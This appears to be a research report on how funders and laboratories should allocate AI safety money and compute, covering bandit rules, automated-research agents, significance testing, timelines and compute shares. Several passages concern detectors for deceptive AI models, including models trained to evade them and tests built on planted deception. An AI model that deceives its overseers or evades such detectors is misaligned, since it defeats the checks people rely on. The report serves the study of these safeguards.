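$$\text{score} = \text{average result} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_k}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trials so far, $n_k$ is the number on this arm, and $b$ sets the size of the bonus. With $b = 0.5$ and 100 trials in total, an arm with 40 successes in 50 trials scores 0.95, while one with 2 successes in 4 scores 1.04 and goes next. The rule needs no initial guess about the success rates, but the usual guarantees assume that those rates stay constant and that the decision-maker has many trials. *Gittins index* calculations have a close connection to this approach: *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) notes that the index is usually itself a form of upper confidence bound.

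*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, chooses each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one. A computer randomly draws a plausible success rate for each arm, based on that arm's record, and plays the arm with the highest draw. In the two-treatment example, the next patient would have a one-in-three chance of getting the untested treatment. Thompson sampling needs initial probabilities for the success rates, and its usual version also assumes that those rates don't change.

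According to Villar and colleagues, nobody had used the bandit solutions in a real clinical trial by 2015, even though trials were the standard example of a bandit problem. One reason was that the rules gave more patients good treatments but made it harder to show which treatment was best. Another was disagreement over whether a trial should aim to treat its own patients as well as possible. The second objection matters less to a research funder, which mainly wants a useful result and has no duty to keep every team's success rate high along the way.

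### How well these rules fit research grants

A funder makes far fewer decisions than these methods assume. In the $60 million example, it makes one large commitment after the pilots and has no later decision that could use what it learns from that commitment. It should therefore choose the line with the best expected return and give no bonus for uncertainty. Thompson sampling would do even worse, because the funder would sometimes spend $45 million on a line it believed was second best.

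Even a funder with many grants rarely has enough for reliable averages. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (Li, Rafferty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two options have success rates 20 percentage points apart. An experiment split evenly between them needs about 200 trials for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A programme with a dozen grants, each trying something different, has to rely mostly on its reviewers' knowledge of the research.

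If a funder makes five awards before the first result arrives, a rule that always picks the highest score would give all five to the same line of research, because its score would not have changed. Thompson sampling would probably spread the awards, but only at random. A better procedure is to choose each grant by asking what the funder would still want to know if the work already under way succeeded.

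A line of research can also change while nobody is funding it. Its staff may leave, or another laboratory may release a tool that makes the work easier. Statisticians call problems like this *restless* bandits, and the Gittins theorem doesn't cover them. A positive result can also lose value as AI systems change. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new generation of models makes A's positive pilot irrelevant. A's probability of working would fall from 0.73 to about 0.56, which is lower than B's 0.63 if B has a recent positive pilot. At each review point, the funder should therefore reconsider stopped lines as well as active ones, and discount old results.

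Most bandit rules also let the decision-maker leave an arm and return to it for free. Suppose A and B both have positive pilots and the funder completes A first. Keeping B's core team together until then would cost $1 million, and rebuilding it later would cost $5 million, so keeping the team is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 20%. A has a 27% chance of failing after a positive pilot, so the funder should pay to keep B's team, provided that it could raise the money to complete B. More generally, the funder shouldn't move money because of a small change in the scores if that would break up a team.

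The hardest problem to fix is that researchers know how the funder will judge them. Unlike a slot machine, a team can change its behaviour to get more money, by choosing easier tests or tuning its detector to the planted examples. Suppose A's team can pass its pilot whether or not its method works, and the funder doesn't notice. The funder would always complete A, and the funder's chance of success would fall to 0.40. If the funder knew, it could ignore A's pilot and complete B or C if either passed, which would raise its chance of success to about 0.51. An independent team should therefore run the test that decides where the money goes, using examples the researchers haven't seen.

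Weitzman's is the most practical of these rules for grantmaking. It suits a funder who has a short list of separate research lines and enough money and time to try them in turn, and the funder can apply the version with pilots from one review point to the next. If the budget or deadline doesn't allow this, the funder should use the case-by-case calculation from the earlier sections and keep Weitzman's formula as a rough check.

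For large grants, the Gittins index and upper-confidence rules are useful only as guidance. They support testing a poorly understood research line early, while there is still money to act on the result, and giving uncertainty less weight as the money runs out. Their exact scores mean little when a funder makes only a few large decisions. Thompson sampling is even less useful here, because a funder can usually find a better way than chance to spread its grants. Within a single line, where a team runs hundreds of small experiments with quick results, any of the three can work as a procedure.

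### Allocation rules in automated research

AI agents that run their own experiments come much closer to these conditions. An agent can propose a change to a program, test it, get a score and try again many times. In Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch system, one agent keeps each change that improves the score and discards the rest, so all its effort goes into a single line of work.

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, built a system that keeps several plans open. One agent writes and revises plans, and another carries them out. Both draw on the same budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The system usually picks branches with high average scores, and does so more strongly as the budget runs out. It chooses among tested branches with probabilities proportional to

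$$Q^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\, 10\right),$$

where $Q$ is a branch's average score and $r$ is the fraction of the budget left. If two branches average 0.6 and 0.4, the better one has a 60% chance of selection at the start. This rises to 69% with half the budget left and 98% with a tenth left.

Yu and colleagues compared allocation rules by changing only how the system selected plans. They used eight tasks. In four, agents had to rediscover published AI research findings, and in the other four they had to make programs faster.

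| Selection rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| PrimeScientist's rule | 0.598 |
| Greedy (highest-scoring branch) | 0.563 |
| UCT (an upper-confidence rule for branching searches) | 0.551 |
| Random | 0.546 |

PrimeScientist's rule had the best average, but each figure comes from only one search per task. Random selection beat it on two of the eight tasks and tied on another. A second comparison used a smaller model on six tasks, with three searches per task for PrimeScientist's rule and two for each alternative. PrimeScientist's rule averaged 0.537, the rule that strongly favoured the best branches averaged 0.507, and random selection averaged 0.502.

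In the same comparison, a fixed rule that moderately favoured the best branches averaged only 0.452, worse than both random selection and strong favouritism. This odd result suggests that chance may account for a good part of the differences, and Yu and colleagues didn't test for statistical significance. The experiments give modest support to exploring early and concentrating later, but they don't reliably rank the rules.

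In comparisons with AutoResearch, the whole PrimeScientist system reduced the number of experiments more clearly than it improved results. On 12 tasks based on published AI findings, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 with about 13 attempts per task, while AutoResearch averaged 0.702 with 27. Much of the score difference came from one task, and without it the averages were 0.753 and 0.727. When Yu and colleagues ran three searches per task on six programming tasks, the average scores were almost identical, at 0.4363 and 0.4359, but PrimeScientist used 21.6 attempts and AutoResearch used 28.4.

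A search with fewer attempts isn't necessarily cheaper. Both systems had the same token budget, and writing a plan can use about as many tokens as carrying one out. Careful planning saves the most money when running an experiment costs more than planning it, which is probably the case for a safety project that has to train a new model for each test.

On the tasks based on published findings, Yu and colleagues ran each plan twice and kept the higher score, which would be risky in safety research. If the funder in the example ran A's pilot twice and called it positive if either run passed, a failing line would pass 36% of the time instead of 20%, assuming the runs were independent. A positive pilot would then justify a probability of only 0.64 that A works. Keeping the higher score is reasonable when looking for a faster program that anyone can check, but it makes false assurance more likely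 when the score itself is uncertain.

Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, studied how quickly automated systems improve, as well as how good their final results are. They averaged the best score so far over the whole budget, so if two searches end with the same score, the one that got there sooner has the higher average. This average is useful to a funder with an uncertain deadline. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the budget, the average equals the expected best score at the deadline.

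Yang and Cao compared four fixed search methods on 12 program-optimisation tasks, with 500 evaluations per search and three searches per task. Some methods improved one program at a time, while others kept several alternatives. No method was the most efficient on every task. Beam search, which repeatedly expands the best candidates, often improved fastest at first. Evolutionary search, which keeps a varied population, did best on tasks where changes often made the program crash. On one task, the method with the best final result wasn't the most efficient.

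They then built *fluid search*, which runs up to 64 sequences of changes and uses a bandit rule to choose which one to continue. Its score for sequence $k$ is

$$U_k = \rho_k + q_k + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n+1)}{n_k+1}}.$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the fraction of the sequence's last five attempts that improved it, and $q_k$ is its best result relative to the best found anywhere. The last term is the usual bonus for having had few attempts. A sequence can therefore get more of the budget because it is improving, because it is already good, or because little is known about it. The system skips sequences that are still waiting for a result, so that it doesn't send every new grant to the same sequence.

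Fluid search had an average efficiency score of 0.780, compared with 0.718 for beam search, the best fixed method. Choosing the most efficient fixed method for each task with hindsight would have scored 0.784. The bandit rule doesn't fully explain this result, because fluid search also restarts stalled sequences, repairs some crashed programs and begins with a smaller pool. Still, these scores suggest that early results can provide enough information to make up for not knowing the best method beforehand.

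These rules depend on quick, trustworthy scores. Yang and Cao's tasks had fixed, cheap, automatic tests with immediate results. The research tasks in PrimeScientist had known answers, so a grader could compare each report with them. One task was close to safety research: finding out whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches an answer. PrimeScientist scored 0.889 on it and AutoResearch scored 0.750, in one search each. But checking a report against a published answer is easier than finding out whether a new deception detector will work on a model trained to evade it.

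An automated system can help a safety team search for a better detector if the team can score each attempt meaningfully. If the score measures only how much planted deception the detector catches, a more efficient search may just sooner find a detector that recognises signs of planting rather than deception. Putting part of the saved effort into better tests would probably help more than running the same search for longer.

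### Significance tests after adaptive allocation

Moving resources towards promising options also makes it harder to judge afterwards which option was best. Suppose two identical methods each succeed half the time. A funder tries each once. One succeeds, the other fails, and the funder gives the next nine trials to the one that succeeded. After those ten trials, that method's success rate is 55% on average, while the other's is still zero. If the funder had kept testing both, the second method's rate would probably have risen towards 50%.

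An ordinary significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed between equally good options, assuming that the results didn't affect how the data were collected. Adaptive allocation changes how often this happens, because an early unlucky result can remain uncorrected. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, a test meant to report a false difference 5% of the time did so 10.8% of the time.

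The tests also become less able to detect real differences, because the apparently worse option gets too few trials. When two success rates are 20 percentage points apart, detecting the difference takes about 200 trials with an even split and can take about 2,000 with Thompson sampling, although Thompson sampling gives more of its trials to the better option.

Li and colleagues correct the false positives by simulation. They assume all the options are equally good, simulate the experiment many times under the same allocation rule, and see how large the differences get by chance. An observed difference counts as significant only if it exceeds the range those simulations usually produce. This kept false positives close to 5% in their tests, but the correction can't restore the information lost by giving one option very few trials.

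Mixing adaptive and even allocation can be a good compromise. Li and colleagues simulated an experiment on six kinds of message meant to help students cope with exam stress. An even split needed 906 participants, and Thompson sampling needed 4,186 after the correction. Assigning 30% of participants at random and the rest by Thompson sampling needed 1,338, and achieved a little over half of Thompson sampling's improvement in average exam scores. Villar and colleagues similarly propose that clinical trials give the standard treatment a fixed share of patients and use a bandit rule only for the new treatments.

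The probability updates in the $60 million example don't need this correction. A positive result from A's pilot still multiplies the odds by four, even if the funder ran the pilot only because B's had failed. Li and colleagues similarly prove that the likelihood ratio between two fully specified hypotheses doesn't depend on the allocation rule. The rule does affect how large that ratio has to be to keep the rate of false positives at a chosen level.

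A funder that has moved money between detectors should give the finalists a new test that doesn't reuse their pilot results. The funder should set the test's size and pass mark in advance, then run the finalists and, for comparison, an existing method on the same unseen models. The detector with the best pilot score was often a little lucky, so it will probably score lower on the new test.

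## How asymmetric stakes change the allocation

The calculations so far assumed that a plan could lose at most the research budget, but the larger losses in AI safety fall outside that budget. Without a working detector, developers may release a deceptive system that does far more than $60 million of damage. False assurance and missed deadlines can also cause serious losses. These losses affect the allocation in different ways, and the size of the damage matters less for dividing a fixed sum than people often assume.

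### When a missing method costs more than the research

Finishing a line after its pilot takes another $45 million. If $V$ is again the value of a working detector in millions of dollars, including the harm it would prevent, and $p$ is the probability that the line produces one, finishing is worthwhile when $pV > 45$, or

$$p > \frac{45}{V}.$$

If a detector is worth $100 million, the threshold is 0.45. Lines A, B and C all exceed it after a positive pilot, at 0.73, 0.63 and 0.50, and fall well below it after a negative one, at 0.14, 0.10 and 0.06. If a detector is worth $1,000 million, the threshold falls to 0.045. Each line, considered alone, then exceeds the threshold even after a negative pilot, so the funder would finish it whatever the pilot's result.

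At these stakes, however, a good result for another line is a better reason to stop a weak line than the weak line's own bad result. If A's pilot is positive and the funder completes A, finishing B after a negative pilot is worth only 0.27 × 0.10 × 1,000, or about $26 million, because B matters only if A fails. If all three pilots are negative, the funder should finish all three lines for $135 million, although C barely covers its cost.

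A funder with $60 million can finish only one line, so it has to compare whole plans. The staged plan is worth $0.544V$ if it is never late, and completing A is worth $0.40V$. The staged plan is therefore worth 1.36 times as much, whether a detector is worth $100 million or $100 billion. The six-month delay from the earlier example lowers that ratio to 1.13, which also doesn't depend on $V$.

With a fixed budget, the size of the stakes doesn't help a funder choose between options, because it multiplies the value of each one equally. The funder still has to compare their chances of success. High stakes are therefore not a reason to commit before there is evidence or to wait for it, though some people argue for each.

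This result holds only if success would achieve the same thing for every option and the money has no use outside the programme. If C could detect deception in a kind of system that A and B can't examine, a success for C would be worth more and $V$ would no longer cancel.

High stakes justify a larger budget. The previous sections compared five plans costing between $50 million and $150 million. With perfect pilots for the staged plan, completing all three lines overtook it at $542 million. With the original error rates and a 25% deadline risk for the staged plan, the best of the five plans changes as follows.

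| Value of a working detector ($ million) | Best plan | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 to 225 | Complete A | 50 |
| 225 to 480 | Start all three, stop two after the pilots | 82.5 |
| 480 to 595 | Complete A and B | 100 |
| Above 595 | Complete all three | 150 |

### When wrongly trusting a method costs more than waiting

The comparison of plans assumed that the funder can tell whether a finished detector works. Suppose instead that the pilots supply all the evidence, and developers have to decide on that basis whether to rely on the detector. Relying on one that works brings a benefit $b$, and relying on one that doesn't costs $L$. If the detector works with probability $q$, relying on it makes sense when $qb > (1-q)L$, or

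$$q > \frac{L}{L+b}.$$

If relying wrongly does nine times as much harm as the benefit $b$ of relying correctly, developers need more than 0.9 confidence before they rely on a direction. One positive pilot raises confidence in A only to 0.73, and relying on it then would do a net harm of $1.7b$ on average. A second, independent positive result multiplies the odds by four again, from 8:3 to 32:3, which raises confidence in A to 0.91. B and C start lower and need three positive results each.

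| $L$ as a multiple of $b$ | Confidence needed | Positive tests needed for A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Unlike $V$, this ratio changes the best way to split $60 million. The staged plan spends $15 million on one pilot for each line. With a ratio of nine, no line can then reach 0.9, so developers should not rely on any detector the programme produces, and the whole $60 million is wasted.

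The same $15 million would pay for three tests of A. A passes all three about 21% of the time, and developers can then be 98% confident in it. After accounting for the harm from relying on A when it doesn't work, this plan is worth $0.16b$ on average. A plan with two tests is worth only $0.04b$, because about one in twelve of the detectors that pass both doesn't work. The funder runs the third test only if A has passed the first two, so it costs $1.4 million on average, and it saves about $3.2 million by stopping some lines before the main stage.

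Replication therefore needs its own budget, or the funder will spend the money on more lines. If A failed its first test, an extra $5 million would let the funder turn to B and test it three times. That would raise the average to at least $0.22b$.

These figures hold only if the tests are independent. Suppose the second test uses deceptive models built the same way as those in the first, and half the failing lines that passed the first test also pass the second. A second positive result then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and A's probability reaches 0.81 instead of 0.91. It is therefore worth paying a different team to run the second test with different models.

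If three tests ran one after another for six months each, a 3% monthly deadline risk would cut the plan's value to about $0.09b$, which is still more than the $0.03b$ for two tests. Running all three at once would avoid most of the delay and cost about $6 million more on average.

Developers can also reduce the harm from wrongly relying on the detector by using it alongside other safeguards and continuing to watch for failures. That harm might then be only twice the benefit of correctly relying on it, in which case one positive pilot would be enough for A. Funders should compare the cost of another replication with the cost of a second safeguard.

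### When late results are worthless

A funder who pays for more testing gives up some speed, and how much that matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. In the 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord gave a general reason to leave direct research until later, which is that people see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that the main danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought such early research might have less than a tenth of the value it would have closer to the danger.

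He thought early effort should go into working out the right direction, building skills and organisations, and attracting more people, since their benefits last longer. He made an exception for research with many steps that must be done in sequence, although he was least sure about how early such work needs to start. At the time, surveys of experts estimated a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 to 2050, so he was planning for a gap of 25 to 35 years.

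The possibility that AI arrives early also warrants more of today's funding than its probability alone would justify. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that if AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on safety, so each extra piece of work matters more. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the work on it, so going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the total work people will have done by the time they need the answer.

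With $S$ for AI arriving soon (within 20 years) and $L$ for AI arriving later (in 20 to 70 years), the relative value of work on the two cases is

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of each case and $n$ measures how relevant today's work will be. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work for early arrival was about three times as valuable, although the colleagues thought early arrival much less likely.

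He also tried the opposite extreme, in which work today attracts more work tomorrow and both fields keep growing exponentially. The ratio of past work on the two problems, with a median of 3, then replaces the last two terms, and the answer drops to about 0.66. The estimates varied so much that one person's figures could favour early arrival and another's late arrival. A handful of guesses from one institute isn't enough to determine the ratio, but a funder can use the formula to see which quantities to debate.

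Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how fast a funder should spend its capital. In their model, money either earns a return or buys research and influence over AI developers. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, and what they buy loses value over time. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It hardly moves when people are very unprepared, climbs steeply in the middle and then levels off. The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximise

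$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt,$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives at time $t$, $Q(t)$ is the chance of success if it does, and $d$ is a discount for other catastrophes. These are the approximate average shares of capital that the model recommended spending each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median arrival of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
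|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% to 6.5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending when time is short, but slower spending when there is plenty of time, because then the funder can let its money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at 3% or less, below every figure in the table. In most cases, the best schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending each year's returns.

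The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The model leaves out safety research that other people pay for. Its estimate of available money drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, which disappeared the next month when his exchange FTX collapsed. A patient funder relying on that money would have lost the chance to spend it.

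Money left over when AGI arrives also has no value in this model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a forum post with another model, instead values remaining capital by its logarithm, which gives the funder a reason to save. Neither model includes pilots, so both can inform how fast to spend but not how large a reserve to keep.

Saving some money for the last months before AGI can still help. In one run of Cook and Corlouer's model, a clear warning let funders spend 10% of their money in the final six months, and the chance of success was 36% higher than without a warning. The prospect of a warning also raised the best rate of spending beforehand.

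### Applying the current forecasts

Forecasts are now earlier than they were when Ord wrote his first essay, but they still vary widely. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, collects several. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

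The forecasts cover slightly different things, but a funder can test a plan against more than one of them. Suppose the deadline for the deception detector is the arrival of the AI in question, and A would take three and a half years from the date of Ord's essay. A six-month delay to run pilots first would fall in the next US presidential term. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term and 35% in the next. If the risk is even within each term, the monthly risk when the detector is due is about 1.4%, which gives a deadline risk of 8%. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, or roughly 0.4% a month, which gives a deadline risk of 2%.

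The staged plan would have a 0.50 probability of success under Kokotajlo's forecast and 0.53 under Ord's, compared with 0.40 for committing to A immediately. The 3% monthly risk in the example was more pessimistic than either forecast. However, developers may decide how to test and release their systems well before transformative AI arrives, and the funder should use that earlier date if it can estimate it.

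Both plans also risk finishing too late, with or without the delay from a pilot. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a research line that takes three and a half years has about a 64% chance of finishing in time. The funder should then complete A outright only if a detector is worth more than about $195 million, compared with $125 million if there were no risk of finishing late. On Ord's forecast, the threshold is about $146 million. A slightly less promising line that finishes in one year could easily be the better choice.

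Applying Cotton-Barratt's formula to these forecasts requires a new dividing line between "soon" and "later". If "soon" means within five years, Ord's one-in-five chance makes $p(S)/p(L)$ equal to 0.25. Ignoring differences in relevance, work for early arrival is worth more than work for later arrival if the later case will eventually receive over four times as much work. It seems quite likely to receive that much, given how fast Coefficient Giving's commitments are growing.

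Sources disagree about how much weight to give scenarios in which AI arrives early. *timelines to what a proposal*, a forum post, weights each period by how much difference people can make in it, and puts 44% of the importance before 2029 and 13% after 2036. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also separates the probability of each arrival date from the impact of acting on it, but questions whether that impact is greater when AI comes soon.

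Ord thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI, while people already working on AI safety may be doing too few long-term projects. On his forecast, a project that needs five years loses only about a fifth of its expected value, and some slow projects have several times the payoff of quick ones. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he accepted that preparing for early arrival has special advantages but argued for a balanced portfolio.

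A funder can act without settling which AI timeline is right. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. When a funder was nearly certain of the wrong forecast, correcting the mistake improved the chance of success by roughly 20% to 40%. Changing the weight on either forecast by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference. It therefore makes sense to revise the allocation when evidence rules out a whole range of dates, but not when a median moves by a few months.

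### How much society should spend

Economists can roughly estimate the stakes from the value that governments already place on avoiding deaths. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the figure of about $10 million per life that US agencies use. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

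In Jones's model, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on lowering a single extinction risk at the end of a period. At the best level of spending, with $s$ as the share of income that goes to reducing the risk,

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \tilde{V}.$$

The first term, $\eta$, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The other two are the risk itself and the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious figures are 0.01, 1% and 180, which give 1.8% of GDP. His full model uses the following assumptions.

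| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that any amount of spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of that removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
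| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

In Jones's baseline case, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When Jones also counted one future generation as large as the present one, the best amount in the baseline case rose to 29.5%.

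Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts one per cent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and related work this year. Jones says in the article that he doesn't know the right amount, only that it is far above current spending.

The most doubtful assumption is how much risk the money would remove. Nobody has measured this, and Jones's simulations draw values evenly from nearly the whole possible range. If spending a full year of GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount to spend falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. It also falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

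The zeros arise partly because the curve he chose has no especially cheap first steps. With a logarithmic curve like Cotton-Barratt's, the first few projects would remove far more risk per dollar than later ones, so some spending would nearly always be worthwhile. Jones's model gives good reason to think much larger budgets could be reasonable. It doesn't show that today's research teams could use $310 billion well, and it covers every way of reducing the risk, not only research. It also doesn't include stages or rival lines of research, so it can't be used to choose between funding A and B.

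### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

Jones's price for a life makes the stopping threshold look almost meaningless. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a detector that lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in 3.4 million would be worth $1 billion. One that lowered it by one chance in 10,000 would be worth $340 billion, and the threshold, $45/V$, would be about 0.0001.

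Critics object that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. However low the probability of success, someone can name stakes large enough to make the expected benefit exceed the cost, especially by counting everyone who might live in the future. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

This would damage a research programme, as the example shows. If a detector is worth $1 billion, the funder stops after two negative pilots, because A's chance of working has fallen below the threshold. At $1 trillion, the funder would keep going until A had failed seven independent pilots. The funder would then be comparing a probability of about 0.00004 with a threshold of 0.000045, and no reviewer can estimate chances that small. A slight error in the test's assumed accuracy would reverse the decision.

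One reply is that the case for spending on AI safety doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or distant generations. Jones uses a 1% risk and counts only people alive today, and most of his simulations still support spending at least 1% of GDP. This is a fair answer for the field as a whole but less convincing for a single grant. The chance that one detector works, developers use it and it prevents a catastrophe may be very small, even if the overall risk is not.

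For a funder choosing among safety projects, the fixed-budget result is a better defence against long shots justified by the size of the stakes. Humanity's survival is equally a reason to fund rival projects, so a long shot must offer a better chance of success per dollar. The funder should therefore stop funding a line of research when another would make better use of the money, and should use $45/V$ only to decide whether the programme as a whole is too small.

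That defence doesn't help someone choosing between AI safety and, say, malaria prevention, where the stakes differ and don't cancel, so the objection still largely holds there. A donor can reasonably refuse to rank an enormous number multiplied by an unmeasured probability above a well-measured benefit. The donor can still set aside a sum for AI safety without claiming that this product determines the amount.

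### When safety research increases the danger

All of this assumes that a working safety method makes people safer. It may not, if it leads developers to release a dangerous system they would otherwise have held back. Safety work can also make AI systems more capable and profitable, an effect that "Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety" studies using simulations.

Suppose a system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a working safety method would cut that to 4%. With probability $a$, the developer would release the system even without the method. Otherwise, the developer would wait for the method and then release. Without the research that produces the method, the risk is $10a$%. With it, the risk is 4%, so the research makes people safer only if $a$ is above 0.4.

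False assurance raises that figure. If developers accept A after one positive pilot, there is a 27% chance that it doesn't work, which would leave the risk at 10%. The average risk after release is then 5.6%, and the research helps only if $a$ is above 0.56. If they wait for two independent positive pilots, the threshold falls to 0.45. Replication therefore also makes the research less likely to do harm by bringing a release forward.

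Developers may also be willing to accept more danger than the public should. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* considers a case in which waiting a year removes a tenth of the risk from releasing an AGI, while humanity faces a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes. In that case, waiting makes sense until the risk falls to about 1%. But the people deciding whether to release a system may care mostly about their own survival, and if they each had a 1% chance of dying each year, they would stop waiting at about 9%. Research that reduces the risk from 12% to 8% could then lead them to release a system that is still far too dangerous for everyone else.

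The usual reply is that competition makes $a$ high. Gilson reports that Jones describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab believes that AI development will continue even if it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals. If that's right, holding back safety research would mostly lead to the same releases with fewer safeguards. The argument is strong when several companies are at a similar stage and weaker when one developer is well ahead or a regulator can block the release.

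Bostrom (2026) questions whether bringing a release forward is a harm. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, since people now alive will die without the medical advances it might bring. Counting only their interests, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many parameter settings in his models, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Someone who gives weight to future generations has much more to lose from a catastrophe and would usually wait longer.

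The danger also varies between research lines. A test that can reveal deception gives developers a reason to delay when it finds some, while a training method that makes a system look well behaved gives them a reason to go ahead, whether or not the behaviour lasts. A funder worried about hastening deployment can favour such tests over such training methods, and can ask developers before the main stage what result would make them postpone a release. If no result would, the test can still help them limit the damage after release, but the funder should value it for that use, with a lower $V$.

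## Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety

A laboratory must choose every week between safety and capability research (work that makes models stronger), whereas a foundation that funds safety research has usually already ruled out spending the money on capabilities. The laboratory's safety experiments need the same chips as its capability research and its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes an October 2026 filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When compute is scarce, using an hour of it for safety means less revenue or slower progress now, in return for a benefit that is uncertain and comes later. Managers who decide case by case can have a good reason to refuse each request and still give safety almost no compute.

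A *safety share* is a fraction of compute or budget that a laboratory sets aside for safety research. The laboratory decides once how much to set aside, so safety teams can plan long experiments and outsiders have a number to check.

A laboratory that reserves a fixed share of its compute for safety can still change how it divides that share among projects. With a 20% share, for example, it could pilot three deception detectors and then move the compute to the best one. However, it cannot move compute out of safety when it has too few safety researchers to use it well.

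### Three proposed shares

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes minimum compute shares that the US government could impose on every leading AI company. Companies would eventually have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise only if the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability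 progress, so the initial stage would work much like a pilot.

The three percentages aren't directly comparable because each is a share of something different. The last column of the table below converts them for a laboratory that uses 45% of its compute to serve customers and the rest for research, assuming its entire research budget goes to compute.

| Proposal | Share for safety | Share of what | As a share of all the laboratory's compute |
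|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Falls as the laboratory buys more chips |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | Research and development budgets | About 18% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 5%, rising to 25% | All compute | 5%, rising to 25% |

The wording of OpenAI's pledge matters a lot when compute is growing quickly. If a laboratory's compute doubles every year, 20% of today's stock will be 10% of the stock in a year and little more than 1% in four years. A promise of 20% of whatever the laboratory owns at the time would provide 16 times as much compute by then.

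### What happened to OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI made the pledge when it set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both leaders resigned less than a year later, in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research.

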